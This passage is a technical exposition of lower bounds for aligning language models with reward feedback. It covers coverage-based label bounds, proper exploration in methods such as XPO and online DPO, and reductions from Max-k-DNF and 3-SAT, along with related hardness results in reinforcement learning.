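p(θ) = ε_ref · exp(s/β) / (1 − ε_ref + ε_ref · exp(s/β)), where s = ⟨θ,θ*⟩.

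In the example, s must be about 0.5 for this probability to reach one half. In 8,000 dimensions, a random direction comes that close to θ* with probability below exp(−1000). The learner also can't approach θ* gradually, because a query at a slightly better θ almost always returns the same null response as a query at a bad one.

Foster and colleagues make this precise by comparing the real run of the algorithm with a blind run, in which every sampling query returns the null response with its zero features and every reward query returns 0. The policy that the blind run outputs doesn't depend on y* or θ*, so on average over the choice of y*, it gives y* a probability of at most 1/|S|. If |S| is at least 8, Markov's inequality implies that this probability exceeds 1/4 with probability at most 1/2. A policy's value is at most the probability it gives y*, and the optimal value is at least 1/2,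 so the blind run succeeds at most half the time. The real run has to succeed three quarters of the time, so the two runs must differ with probability at least 1/4.

They can differ only if a real oracle returns a non-null answer. Until then the learner has seen only null answers, so its next query is independent of y* and θ*, whatever its strategy. It is therefore enough to bound the chance of a discovery for each query and add up the bounds.

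A reward query makes a discovery only if it names y*, which has a chance of at most 1/|S|.

For a sampling query, θ is fixed and θ* points in a random direction. The directions with s > β form a spherical cap, the part of a sphere beyond a flat cut. A standard estimate says that this cap takes up at most a fraction exp(−β²d/2) of the sphere. Outside the cap, exp(s/β) is at most e, so tilting the policy towards θ raises the chance of producing y* by a factor of less than three. The overall chance is at most of order

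ε_ref + exp(−β²d/2).

In the example, the two parts are about 0.00012 and 0.00005, so a sampling query makes a discovery less than once in 5,000 attempts.

Adding up over all queries, the real and the blind run differ with probability at most

O(ε_ref + exp(−β²d/2)) · T_comp + T_data/|S|.

If T_data and T_comp were both below the theorem's thresholds, this sum would be less than 1/4, which is a contradiction.

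The proof doesn't limit what the learner computes between queries, so the lower bound holds even for a learner with unlimited computing power, and even if P = NP. Only experiments can show whether the reference policies that developers actually use have poor coverage.

### How many features are needed

The condition d ≥ 1/β³ looks restrictive. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model whose hidden state has 896 numbers. With d = 896 and β = 0.05, the term exp(β²d/2) is only about 3, so the theorem gives almost no useful bound.

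The weakness is in the estimate with the spherical cap, and a different estimate removes most of it. For a random direction θ*, the average of exp(s/β) is at most exp(1/(2β²d)). Since p(θ) is at most ε_ref · exp(s/β)/(1 − ε_ref), the chance of a discovery is at most

ε_ref · exp(1/(2β²d)) / (1 − ε_ref).

The exponential factor is at most 1.65 when d is at least 1/β². The rest of the proof doesn't change, so 1/β² features are enough for a lower bound of order min{exp(1/(2β)), C*}. At β = 0.05, that is 400 features instead of 8,000.

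The difference is largest for small β. With d = 8,000 and a large C*, the numbers are:

| β | exp(1/(2β)) | exp(β²d/2) | Theorem's bound, without the constant | Chance of discovery per sampling query, by the second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 148 | 2 × 10^17 | 148 | at most 1 in 147 |
| 0.05 | 22,000 | 22,000 | 22,000 | at most 1 in 21,500 |
| 0.025 | 485 million | 12 | 12 | at most 1 in 440 million |

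The second estimate also gives an explicit constant. When |Y| is extremely large and the learner asks for few labels, the blind run almost never succeeds. A learner that succeeds with probability 3/4 at β = 0.05 must therefore make at least 0.75 × 21,500, or about 16,000, sampling queries. Drawing from the reference policy until y* appears reaches the same success rate after about 30,500 draws, so no strategy beats this repeated sampling by more than a factor of two on this problem. For linear softmax policies in general, SpannerSampling draws a number of samples proportional to C_cov, with further factors polynomial in the other quantities.

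### What the oracle hides

The theorem's reach depends on what the oracle conceals, and log-probabilities are probably the most important omission. Foster and colleagues say that they left them out because this simplifies the lower bound. On the hard problem they would make a great difference. The log-probability of the null response under π_θ is

log(1 − ε_ref) − log(1 − ε_ref + ε_ref · exp(s/β)),

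which depends on s. If the oracle reported this number, every null answer would tell the learner the inner product of θ and θ*. Querying once along each of the d coordinate axes would determine θ* completely, and a query at θ* itself would then almost certainly produce y*. At β = 0.025 that is 8,001 queries in place of hundreds of millions. (The learner would need high numerical precision, because the log-probabilities in question differ from zero by only about 2 × 10^−9.)

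This also explains how XPO can find y* with very few labels. On this problem its exploration bonus favours π_θ*, the policy in the class that makes the null response least likely. If XPO could evaluate its bonus exactly, it would choose θ* after the first round. With only the sampling oracle, it can't evaluate the bonus, because the normalising constant of π_θ depends on the features of a response that XPO has never sampled.

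The log-probabilities of the reference policy alone wouldn't help the learner in the same way. Suppose the reference policy is uniform over strings of H bits, and a single hidden string has reward 1 and the feature vector θ*. Knowing that every string has probability 2^−H doesn't help the learner find the hidden one, so with the weak oracle and few labels it still has to draw about 2^H strings. The information that would undermine the lower bound comes from the log-probabilities of the tilted policies π_θ. For whole responses these are hard to compute, since the normalising constant is a sum over every possible response. But a network that generates text token by token can compute its own log-probabilities for any setting of its weights, and Foster and colleagues leave lower bounds for such access to future work.

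Restricting θ to the unit ball also matters. Suppose the learner could sample from π_θ with θ of length 100, which amounts to dividing the temperature by 100. In 8,000 dimensions, a random θ of this length has an inner product above 0.5 with θ* about a third of the time, so a few queries would find y*. As θ grows longer, sampling turns into maximisation, and the oracle returns the response with the highest ⟨θ,φ(x,y)⟩. Much of the older work on linear bandits assumes an optimisation oracle that does this. With such an oracle, a learner could try any θ and then −θ, and one of the two would return y*. Foster and colleagues note that sampling and optimisation are not equivalent in general. The sampling oracle seems more realistic because language models are built for sampling and have no direct way to search all responses for the best one. Still, this construction doesn't rule out fast learning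 with the strong oracle and a much larger parameter set. With the weak oracle, the problem stays hard because the learner can't choose θ.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the learner doesn't know the features in advance. If it did, it could search the responses for one with a non-zero feature vector. This would take up to |Y| steps but no sampling queries, so T_comp would no longer be a sensible measure of running time. Foster and colleagues point out that a version of the theorem with known features would have to assume that the learner can't request rewards for responses the oracle hasn't produced. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that inspect the network's weights instead of sampling from it.

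### Later lower bounds with richer access

Some later papers give the learner more information about the base model. Rohatgi and colleagues study how to sample from π*_β for a given prompt. The algorithms they consider can sample the next token after any partial response and see the probability that the base model gives it. Even so, they show that running time must depend on the coverage of whole responses if the algorithm can score only finished ones. One would expect this from the example with H bits, because the base model's probabilities describe what it tends to write and needn't contain any information about the reward.

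A process verifier, which assesses partial responses, can help. With an exact verifier, the algorithm can determine how to reweight each token, and sampling no longer depends on whole-response coverage. This benefit may disappear if the verifier is only approximate. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) considers samplers that can draw next tokens from the base model and query an approximate reward model on any partial response. It proves worst-case lower bounds that grow exponentially with response length, both with and without the reward model. One of them applies even when the reward model has bounded Bellman error, which measures how inconsistent its score for a partial response is with its scores one token later.

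These results concern sampling from a target policy when the algorithm can query the reward or an approximation to it. They don't count labels separately from samples, so they don't extend the trade-off in Theorem 2.1. But they suggest that access to the base model's log-probabilities isn't enough to make poor coverage harmless.

How much more do log-probabilities reveal than samples? *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) gives a partial answer for single tokens. Logits are the scores that a model turns into next-token probabilities. An algorithm that can only sample next tokens can estimate them to within ε, using a number of samples of order

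exp(2λ) · |Σ| · log(|Σ|/δ)/ε²,

where |Σ| is the size of the vocabulary and λ reflects how large the logits can be. When no token is extremely unlikely, samples are therefore a workable substitute. In the problem with the hidden response, this substitution fails. The useful signal in the null response's log-probability is of the order of ε_ref, and a learner that estimates it from samples needs at least about 1/ε_ref of them, which is the cost it was trying to avoid.

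### Base models that come from training

The hard problem relies on an artificial reference policy, whereas real ones come out of pre-training. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) models both pre-training and post-training. Its models produce N tokens from a vocabulary of size k, using fixed features and one trainable linear layer. Each prompt has a single correct response, and some setting of the layer scores every correct token at least γ higher than its competitors. The learner sees correct responses during pre-training. After that, it receives only a reward of 1 for a completely correct response and 0 for anything else.

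On prompts where the base model already gives the correct response a probability of at least α, a variant of policy gradient reaches a likelihood of 1 − ε after about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² reward queries, up to logarithmic factors. This is nearly optimal. If the base model does no better than random guessing, α is k^−N, and the number of queries grows exponentially with response length. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, any post-training algorithm may need exponentially many reward queries to improve significantly on a base model trained by stochastic gradient descent. A better pre-training algorithm can't remove this barrier unless it has enough labelled examples that plain gradient descent would nearly solve the problem with them.

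Here the learner needs exponentially many labels. This is consistent with the label bounds for XPO and KL-UCB, which rely on rewards that are linear in a moderate number of features. An all-or-nothing reward for an exact sequence need not have this structure, and a failed attempt may rule out only the response the learner tried.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also criticise the coverage coefficient because its definition doesn't depend on how good the final model has to be. Suppose the base model solves 99% of prompts at least one time in ten and the remaining 1% one time in a million. For small β, C_cov is then close to a million because of that 1%, even though a developer who needs only 98% accuracy can ignore the difficult prompts. Their alternative, the Likelihood Quantile, is based on the share of prompts for which the base model's chance of a correct response reaches a given level. The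 criticism matters for upper bounds, where C_cov may greatly overstate the work required. It doesn't weaken Theorem 2.1, because the hard problem in that theorem has a single prompt that the learner can't skip.

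## Reductions from a hard logic problem: methods that explore with their own policies

Many methods can't learn efficiently under poor coverage, even if the learner has time to draw samples until the rare good responses appear and only labels are scarce. Foster and colleagues proved, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that a method can't both run fast and use few labels if it requests rewards only for responses sampled from policies in its own class. Online DPO and XPO both explore this way.

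The proof is a reduction that converts any fast, label-efficient method of this kind into a fast algorithm for a logic problem that most complexity theorists believe is hard.

### Proper and improper learning

Learning theorists have known since the 1980s that restricting the learner can make an easy problem hard. The classic examples come from the probably approximately correct (PAC) model, in which a learner sees labelled examples from an unknown distribution and must output a rule that classifies most new examples correctly. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) surveys both such hardness results and the efficient algorithms.

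A 3-term DNF formula is an OR of three terms, each of which is an AND of variables or negated variables, such as (x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and not x₄) or x₅. When such a formula labels the examples, a proper learner must output a 3-term DNF formula, while an improper learner may output any rule it can evaluate quickly.

Pitt and Valiant showed in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* that proper learning is infeasible here, even with two terms, unless R = NP. R, now usually written RP, is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a polynomial-time randomised algorithm that never wrongly answers yes and, when the correct answer is yes, answers no at most half the time.

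*an un pac learnable problem* (2014) explains the proof for three terms, which uses graph colouring. Deciding whether the vertices of a graph can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour is NP-complete. The reduction gives each vertex a variable and a positive example in which only that variable is false. It gives each edge a negative example in which only the variables of its two endpoints are false. If a 3-term formula fits all these examples, each vertex can be coloured according to a term that accepts its example. Two neighbours can't share a term, because that term would contain no negations and neither of their variables, so it would also accept the negative example for their edge. A proper learner therefore finds a valid colouring whenever one exists.

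An improper learner avoids the difficulty. The rule "for every edge, at least one endpoint's variable is true" fits the examples of every graph, whether or not three colours are enough, and writing it down doesn't require knowing a colouring. More generally, multiplying out a 3-term DNF formula gives an AND of clauses with three literals each (a literal is a variable or its negation). There are only about n³ such clauses for n variables. The learner starts with all of them and deletes each clause that a positive example violates, which takes polynomial time.

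### Proper exploration

In the DNF example, the restriction applies to the learner's output, whereas Foster and colleagues restrict the responses that an alignment algorithm submits for scoring. Their Definition 4.1 calls an alignment algorithm proper if every response it submits to the reward oracle is a sample from π_θ for some θ in the parameter set Θ. The algorithm may choose θ based on everything it has seen so far, but it may not look at the sample and then decide whether to submit it.

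The reference policy is π_θ with θ = 0, so it belongs to the class, and a learner that samples from it and submits every sample explores properly. SpannerSampling also samples from the reference policy in its first phase, but it is improper because it submits only the pairs of responses whose features are informative.

The definition doesn't restrict the final policy. The paper's abstract suggests that it does, by describing the methods as ones that "produce proper policies", and the introduction refers to methods that also output a policy from the class. A remark after the theorem clarifies that only the exploration has to be proper. The result therefore also covers a method that explores with linear softmax policies but returns something more elaborate, such as a sampler that draws many responses and filters them.

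### The conjecture and the theorem

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of a formula, where each clause is an OR of up to three literals. The Randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis states that no randomised algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^o(n), where solving means answering yes with probability at least 1/2 if the formula is satisfiable and always answering no otherwise. Foster and colleagues let n be the number of clauses. Others often use the number of variables, and the two versions are equivalent by the sparsification lemma. The hypothesis is unproved and stronger than the assumption that RP and NP differ.

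Theorem 4.1 assumes this hypothesis. It concerns linear softmax policies with R_max = 1 and parameter vectors of length at most √d. No proper alignment algorithm can have both of these properties on all such problems:

- T_data is polynomial in d, 1/β, 1/ε and 1/δ.
- T_comp and the running time are polynomial in d, exp(1/β), 1/ε and 1/δ.

The theorem holds even if the learner has the strong sampling oracle and there is only one prompt. It also holds if the learner can call an oracle that projects any vector onto Θ, an operation that gradient methods often need.

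Under the two conditions, the number of labels may grow only polynomially in 1/β, but the running time may grow polynomially in exp(1/β). Since C_cov is at most exp(1/β) when R_max = 1, this is enough time to draw any number of samples polynomial in C_cov from the reference policy. The difficulty of sampling rare responses therefore can't explain the theorem. SpannerSampling satisfies both conditions, but it selects responses to label differently from the excluded methods.

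The theorem is about problems where C_cov is too large for the allowed number of labels but not for the allowed computing time, so coverage that meets only the computing limit doesn't make proper exploration efficient. Foster and colleagues note that online DPO needs a number of labels polynomial in C_cov and the other quantities. If C_cov is itself polynomial in d, then online DPO is efficient in both labels and computing time.

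### Turning a formula into an alignment problem

The logic problem behind the theorem is Max-k-DNF. An instance has d variables and m clauses. Each clause is an AND of k literals, and the task is to find out how many clauses a single assignment can satisfy. (In a k-term DNF formula, k counts the terms, whereas here it counts the literals in each clause.)

Foster and colleagues convert such a formula into an alignment problem as follows:

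- There is one response for each clause, and one null response.
- The reference policy gives each clause a probability of exp(−1/β)/m and the null response the rest.
- The feature vector of a clause has the entry 1/k for each variable that the clause requires to be true, −1/k for each variable that it requires to be false, and 0 elsewhere. The features of the null response are all 0.
- The parameter set Θ is the cube of vectors whose entries lie between −1 and 1. Each corner of the cube is an assignment, with 1 for true and −1 for false.
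- The true parameter θ* is an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible, and the reward of a response is the inner product of its features with θ*.

Suppose θ is a corner of the cube that satisfies a given clause. The inner product is then 1, and the factor exp(1/β) in the softmax formula cancels the factor exp(−1/β) in the reference probability, so the clause has weight 1/m, while the null response has weight about 1. If θ violates even one literal, the inner product is at most (k − 1)/k and the weight is at most exp(−1/(βk))/m, which is negligible for small β. The same bound holds inside the cube when the signs of θ do not satisfy the clause.

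The probability that π_θ produces a clause therefore measures how good the assignment given by the signs of θ is. This probability is at most twice the fraction of clauses that the assignment satisfies, plus a negligible term. For the optimal policy, it is at least half the largest fraction that any assignment can satisfy.

(The rewards in this version lie between −1 and 1. Adding a constant feature and halving the others brings them into the usual range from 0 to 1 without affecting the argument.)

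As an example, take the variables a, b and c and these four clauses:

a ∧ b,  a ∧ ¬c,  ¬a ∧ c,  b ∧ ¬c.

If a and b are true and c is false, three of the clauses hold. No other assignment satisfies more than one. With β = 0.1, the policies behave like this:

| θ | Clauses satisfied by the signs of θ | Probability of a non-null response |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0), the reference policy | – | 0.005% |
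| (1, −1, 1) | 0 | 0.003% |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 20% |
| (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 3 | 0.5% |
| (1, 1, −1), the optimal policy | 3 | 43% |

An improper learner can solve this problem with three labels. It draws from the reference policy, which produces a clause about once in 22,000 draws, and discards null responses and repeats. After about 140,000 draws on average, it has seen a ∧ b, b ∧ ¬c and at least one of the other two clauses. Their rewards give the equations a + b = 2, b − c = 2 and a − c = 2, so the learner obtains θ* = (1, 1, −1), and with it the best assignment, without searching.

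A proper learner that sampled from the reference policy would have to submit all 140,000 draws. It can do much better by choosing another θ, and in this example it could try all eight corners of the cube. But with d variables there are 2^d corners, and the only policies that often produce clauses are those whose θ is already a fairly good assignment.

### Running the learner with false rewards

Suppose some proper algorithm has both properties that the theorem excludes. To get information about a formula, the reduction runs this algorithm on the corresponding alignment problem and simulates the two oracles. Sampling from π_θ is easy because the formula determines the features and the reference policy. The rewards are a problem because they depend on θ*, the assignment that the reduction is looking for. Foster and colleagues therefore return a reward of 0 every time.

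This answer is correct for the null response but may be wrong for a clause. If the algorithm uses T labels and every policy it explores with produces a clause with probability at most 1/(4T), then with probability at least 3/4 it never submits a clause, and every answer it receives is correct. It then behaves as it would on the real problem and usually finds a nearly optimal policy. A policy falls short of the optimal value by β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy, so a nearly optimal policy must produce clauses almost as often as the optimal one does. The signs of its θ then satisfy a good share of the clauses.

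Alternatively, at some point the algorithm explores with a policy that produces a clause with probability above 1/(4T). The rewards may be wrong from then on and the rest of the run may be useless, but the reduction needs only this policy. Since the algorithm is proper, the policy is π_θ for a θ that the algorithm has specified, and the signs of that θ satisfy at least roughly 1/(8T) of the clauses.

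To make this precise, let s be a fraction of clauses, and set

β = 1/(k² log(16/s)) and ε = s²β/16.

If some assignment satisfies at least a fraction s of the clauses and T is at most 2^k, the reduction finds, with probability at least 1/4, an assignment that satisfies more than a fraction s/(16T) of them. It counts the satisfied clauses before answering yes, so it never answers yes when no good assignment exists. The hypothesis about 3-SAT allows this one-sided error.

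The argument fails for improper exploration. An improper learner could save a clause drawn from the reference policy and submit it later. To answer correctly, the reduction would have to determine whether θ* satisfies that clause, and it would have no θ from which to read off a good assignment.

The reduction also fails for a learner that uses many labels. The assignment it finds may be worse than the best one by a factor of 16T. A random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 2^−k, so on average it comes within a factor of 2^k of the best. If T were as large as exp(1/β), the reduction would do no better than choosing an assignment at random.

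### Making the approximation hard

The reduction solves Max-k-DNF only approximately, so the proof needs formulas for which even a rough approximation is hard. Foster and colleagues show that, for any constant c > 1, it is hard to distinguish formulas in which some assignment satisfies at least m/d clauses from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than m/d^c. The gap between the two must exceed the number of labels, and it does for large enough c because T is polynomial in d.

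Foster and colleagues start from a theorem that Siu On Chan published in 2016 about constraints on k₀ variables that accept only 2k₀ of the 2^k₀ possible patterns of true and false. Chan proved that it is NP-hard to tell whether the best assignment satisfies almost all of the constraints or hardly more than a random assignment would. Foster and colleagues replace each constraint with 2k₀ clauses, one for each accepted pattern, so an assignment that satisfies the constraint satisfies exactly one of its clauses. For k₀ = 20, the problem is then to tell whether the best assignment satisfies about one clause in 40 or only about one in a million.

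The gap then has to grow with d, so the reduction uses a new formula with one clause for every ordered list of t old clauses. Each new clause is the AND of the old clauses on its list. If an assignment satisfies a fraction s of the old clauses, it satisfies s^t of the new ones. In the example with a, b and c, t = 2 gives 16 clauses, of which the best assignment satisfies 9. For k₀ = 20 and t = 2, the two fractions become one in 1,600 and about one in a trillion. If d = 40^t, they are about 1/d and 1/d^3.8, and a larger k₀ increases the second exponent.

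The theorem depends on the number of clauses, m, growing faster than any polynomial in d, which it does because t grows as log d. A proper learner can always target a single clause by choosing a θ that satisfies it, and it then produces that clause with probability at least 1/(2m). If m were polynomial in d, the learner could target d suitable clauses in turn and collect all the labels it needs in about 2md attempts.

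These choices also explain why the theorem assumes the Randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis. The number k of literals per clause grows as log d, so 1/β grows as log³ d and exp(1/β) as exp(C log³ d) for some constant C. A learner that takes this long is slower than polynomial, so its existence wouldn't contradict the assumption that RP and NP differ. But it would imply an algorithm for 3-SAT that is much faster than exponential. The proof excludes even running times of 2^(d^η), where η > 0 depends on how fast the number of labels grows. For the theorem as stated, it would be enough to assume that no randomised algorithm solves 3-SAT in exp(polylog d) time, because every step of the reduction takes at most that long.

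The argument so far assumes that the final policy also belongs to the class, because the reduction extracts an assignment from its θ. Foster and colleagues remove this assumption with imitation learning. They sample from whatever policy the algorithm returns and fit a linear softmax policy to the samples by maximum likelihood. The fit requires no further labels, and gradient ascent can compute it efficiently because the maximisation problem is concave. Therefore, if a proper explorer could quickly find any good policy, it could also quickly find a good linear softmax policy.

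The hardness of the alignment problem thus comes from having to obtain informative labels with policies from the class. Once those labels are available, linear regression recovers θ*. In the classical DNF result, by contrast, a proper learner has all the data it needs but can't find a formula of the required form.

### Consequences for XPO and similar methods

XPO minimises the DPO loss plus an exploration bonus. It explores properly, since it samples both responses in each pair from policies in the class and submits both for labelling. It uses polynomially many labels, so by Theorem 4.1 no algorithm can, in general, carry out its minimisation for linear softmax policies in time polynomial in d, exp(1/β), 1/ε and 1/δ. Xie and colleagues had left open whether XPO can be implemented efficiently.

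The construction shows where XPO gets stuck. On the hard problems, nearly all the early responses are null, so only the bonus matters. It favours the θ with the largest normalising constant

Z_θ ≈ 1 + (fraction of clauses that θ satisfies),

where the approximation holds at the corners of the cube. Because Z_θ is convex in θ, its maximum over the cube lies at a corner. In the example with a, b and c, XPO would go straight to (1, 1, −1) and start producing clauses. For a large formula, its first serious optimisation step is Max-k-DNF itself.

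A better bonus can't remove this obstacle. Foster and colleagues point out that any algorithm that finds its exploration policies by minimising a loss over the class is proper, whatever the loss. No such method can have both an easy minimisation and a label count that is always polynomial. The minimisation is easy for online DPO, so online DPO must sometimes need too many labels. Foster and colleagues' list of proper methods includes VPO, or value-incentivised preference optimisation. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) explains that the online version of VPO effectively adds a negative KL term to the DPO loss to encourage exploration.

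*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) examines how efficiently XPO, VPO and a similar method called SELM use labels, rather than computation. Their bonus rewards uncertainty about how much better a response is than the responses of a fixed calibration policy. According to the paper, this is the wrong target and can make exploration inefficient. A better target might reduce the number of labels needed, but Theorem 4.1 would still apply if the learner used the new bonus to select policies from the class.

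Randomisation is another common remedy. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that optimistic bonuses often lead to intractable optimisation problems, even in small decision problems with known dynamics, and proposes randomised exploration as a tractable alternative. This doesn't conflict with the result of Foster and colleagues, because the settings differ, but Theorem 4.1 also covers randomised learners. On the hard problems, a random corner of the cube satisfies only about a 2^−k fraction of the clauses on average, and in the proof k is large enough that 2^k exceeds the number of labels. A learner that explored with random corners would therefore usually see only null responses.

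Researchers still propose methods that search for an exploration policy in this way. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an algorithm, DENPO, that updates its main policy and then calls an "exploration oracle" to find a second policy that generates one response of each pair. In practice, DENPO replaces the oracle with a DPO-style loss. DENPO is designed for general preferences that need not come from a reward function, so Theorem 4.1 doesn't directly cover its objective. Still, the theorem is a reason not to assume that such an oracle can be implemented efficiently.

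The theorem rules out an efficient procedure that is guaranteed to work on every linear softmax problem. Gradient descent on XPO's loss could still perform well on a given language model, because a local minimum may be good enough on the problems that occur in practice. Only experiments can show how often it is.

### How far the result reaches

In one respect, Theorem 4.1 is more robust than the lower bound based on coverage. That bound depends on the oracle's concealing the log-probabilities of the tilted policies π_θ. Foster and colleagues remark that Theorem 4.1 still holds if the oracle reveals them, because the reduction can compute them from the formula. For the same reason, it wouldn't help the learner to know every feature vector in advance. (*The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026), which varies how the learner can access the model while keeping the feedback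 fixed, reports results in agreement with those of Foster and colleagues where the access models overlap. That agreement concerns coverage and not proper exploration.)

The result is narrower in other respects. The features encode a formula built to be hard, while the features that a trained network computes may have structure that makes the problem much easier. The parameter set is a cube with corners at distance √d from the origin, while the coverage lower bound uses a ball of radius 1. Shrinking the cube to fit inside this ball, with features of length at most 1, would reduce the reward of a satisfied clause from 1 to √(k/d), so the proof doesn't carry over directly to the smaller parameter set.

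The required accuracy is also very high. The normalising constant of the optimal policy is at most about 2 in this construction, so the optimal value is at most about β log 2, and the reference policy is already within that distance of the optimum. In the example with a, b and c, the whole benefit of learning is 0.056. In the formulas used in the proof, an assignment can satisfy only about one clause in d, and the benefit shrinks to roughly β/d. A learner with the target ε = 1/4, at which the coverage lower bound already applies, could return the reference policy unchanged. The theorem excludes algorithms that stay polynomial in 1/ε down to an ε of about β/(16d²). It leaves open whether a proper learner can reach a coarser target quickly.

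The proof also uses extremely small values of β. XPO's label count grows as d²/ε². With the proof's constants, a count of this size requires clauses of k ≥ 129 literals, and since β is less than 1/k², it must be below 0.00006. A sharper proof might work with a larger β. But for any fixed β, exp(1/β) is a constant, so a theorem about growth rates gives no running time for a model trained at, say, β = 0.05.

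Finally, what counts as "proper" depends on the class of policies, and the proof applies only to linear softmax policies. In a larger class, some policy might produce a chosen clause with high probability, so a learner could submit it without filtering. Foster and colleagues ask whether training could produce policies better suited to exploration, perhaps through a different form of regularisation. They point out that ignoring the estimated reward wherever the features are too uncertain, a fairly simple change to the linear softmax form, already helps SpannerSampling.

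## Reductions under other assumptions: known rewards, general reinforcement learning and many objectives

In the hard problems behind Theorem 4.1, anyone who knows θ* can sample from the optimal policy, and the difficulty is finding θ* through proper exploration. Other problems can be hard because the learner can't sample from the optimal policy even when it knows the reward exactly. In problems with many steps, the learner may also have to explore an unfamiliar environment. Only some of the theorems about these cases apply to language-model alignment.

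### When the reward is known

Suppose the prompt is a 3-SAT formula with n variables, the responses are the 2^n strings of n bits, and the reference policy is uniform. A string has reward 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. The learner can compute this reward itself, so it needs no labels. Let β = 1/(2n).

By the closed form, the optimal policy gives each satisfying string a weight of exp(1/β) = exp(2n) and every other string a weight of 1. There are at most 2^n other strings. If the formula is satisfiable, a sample from the optimal policy therefore fails to satisfy it with probability at most

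2^n / exp(2n) < 0.271^n,

which is about 1 in 220 billion for n = 20.

A fast sampler would thus give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, which draws one string and answers yes only if the string satisfies the formula. The algorithm is never wrong when it answers yes, so no polynomial-time sampler exists unless RP = NP. Under the Randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, the sampler's running time must be exponential in n, and hence in 1/β.

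Finding an approximately optimal policy is still hard. The optimal value is β log Z, which is at least 1 − (log 2)/2, or about 0.65. The KL term can only lower a policy's value, so a policy within 1/4 of the optimum must have an expected reward of at least 0.40. Each sample from it then satisfies the formula with probability at least 0.40, so a few samples are usually enough to find a satisfying assignment.

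This argument gives the learner full access to the formula, the reference probabilities and the reward, whereas the coverage lower bound depends on hiding information from the learner. However, this argument relies on an unproved conjecture.

Coverage is still poor in this example. If s strings satisfy the formula, C_cov is about 2^n/s, which is also the average number of uniform draws needed to find one of them. A learner whose running time may grow with C_cov can therefore keep drawing until it finds one. So the argument gives a negative answer to the strict version of the question about polynomial bounds but does not resolve the lenient version. It also holds only if β shrinks as n grows. For a fixed β, rejection sampling takes at most about exp(1/β) draws, however long the strings are. If only one string satisfies the formula, the optimal policy usually produces some other string once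 β exceeds about 1.44/n, which is 0.072 for n = 20.

The example fits the linear softmax form with a single feature, equal to the reward, and θ* = 1. One query to the strong oracle at θ = 1 then returns a satisfying assignment almost surely. Finding one without the oracle would take exponential time under the hypothesis. Theorem 4.1 holds even for learners with this oracle, so the hardness it proves can't come from the hardness of sampling.

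The argument is short enough that it may well be folklore. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a closely related one, which constructs decision problems from 3-SAT formulas. Very simple circuits can compute the transitions and rewards, but computing the optimal policy is NP-hard because its first action reveals whether the formula is satisfiable. The result is for ordinary reinforcement learning, so it does not use a uniform reference policy or a small β.

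### Linear value functions

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the learner observes a state at each step and chooses an action, which brings a reward and leads to a new state. The optimal value V*(s) is the highest expected total reward starting from state s, and Q*(s,a) is the same quantity when the first action is a.

Du and others (2021) showed that if V* and Q* are both linear in d known features, the number of samples needed is polynomial in d, regardless of the number of states. But under the same assumption, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022) proved in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* that, unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a policy within 1/4 of the optimum with probability 9/10, even with deterministic transitions and two actions per state.

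The reduction starts from a 3-SAT formula with v variables that has at most one satisfying assignment, w*. In the version with three actions, it works like this:

- Each state consists of an assignment w and a depth l, the number of steps taken so far.
- The three actions flip the three variables of the first clause that w violates. Since w* satisfies this clause, at least one of the flips brings w closer to w*.
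- The episode ends when the learner reaches w* or after H steps. The expected reward is then (1 − (l + dist(w,w*))/(H + v))^r, where dist counts the variables on which w and w* differ.

A correct flip adds one to the depth and subtracts one from the distance, so the expression for the reward stays constant along an optimal path and is therefore also the formula for V*. Expanding the power gives a polynomial of degree r in the entries of w*, with at most about 2v^r terms. The products of entries of w* form the unknown parameter vector, and the coefficients are the features, which the reduction can compute without knowing w*.

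To run a learner on this problem, the reduction has to supply rewards. It can recognise w*, but it can't compute the reward for other assignments at the last level, so it returns 0 for them, as Foster and colleagues do in their proof. With H = v^r, the true expected reward at the last level is at most v^(r−r²), which is too small for a learner with limited time to detect. For a learner that runs in time d², the proof takes r = 16, which gives about v^16 features and a last-level reward of at most v^−240. The optimal value is at least 1/2, so a good policy has to reach w*.

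Under the Randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, the same paper proves a lower bound on running time that grows slightly faster than any polynomial in d. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) strengthens this to a bound exponential in the number of features and the horizon. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) requires more functions to be linear, namely the value functions of all policies in a given set, and still proves hardness by reduction from a version of Max-3-SAT.

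### Exploration and prediction

Kane and colleagues let the learner look up the transition from any state. In *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) consider an environment that the learner has to discover for itself. In their block MDPs, a small number of hidden states generate a huge number of possible observations, as when a robot's camera records a slightly different image each time the robot enters the same room. Each observation determines the hidden state, but the learner doesn't know the function that maps observations to hidden states.

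They compare regression with exploration. Regression here means predicting a label that depends on the hidden state, from labelled observations. Exploration means finding a small set of policies that together reach every hidden state about as often as possible. They prove that for some families of block MDPs, exploration takes longer than regression by a factor larger than any chosen power of the problem size.

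The proof assumes that a version of learning parities with noise, a standard problem in cryptography, is hard. The learner sees random bit vectors, each with the parity of its entries at a secret set of positions, which is the same for every vector. Each parity bit is wrong with probability 1/2 − δ. Hard here means that the time needed to find the secret set grows faster than any polynomial in 1/δ.

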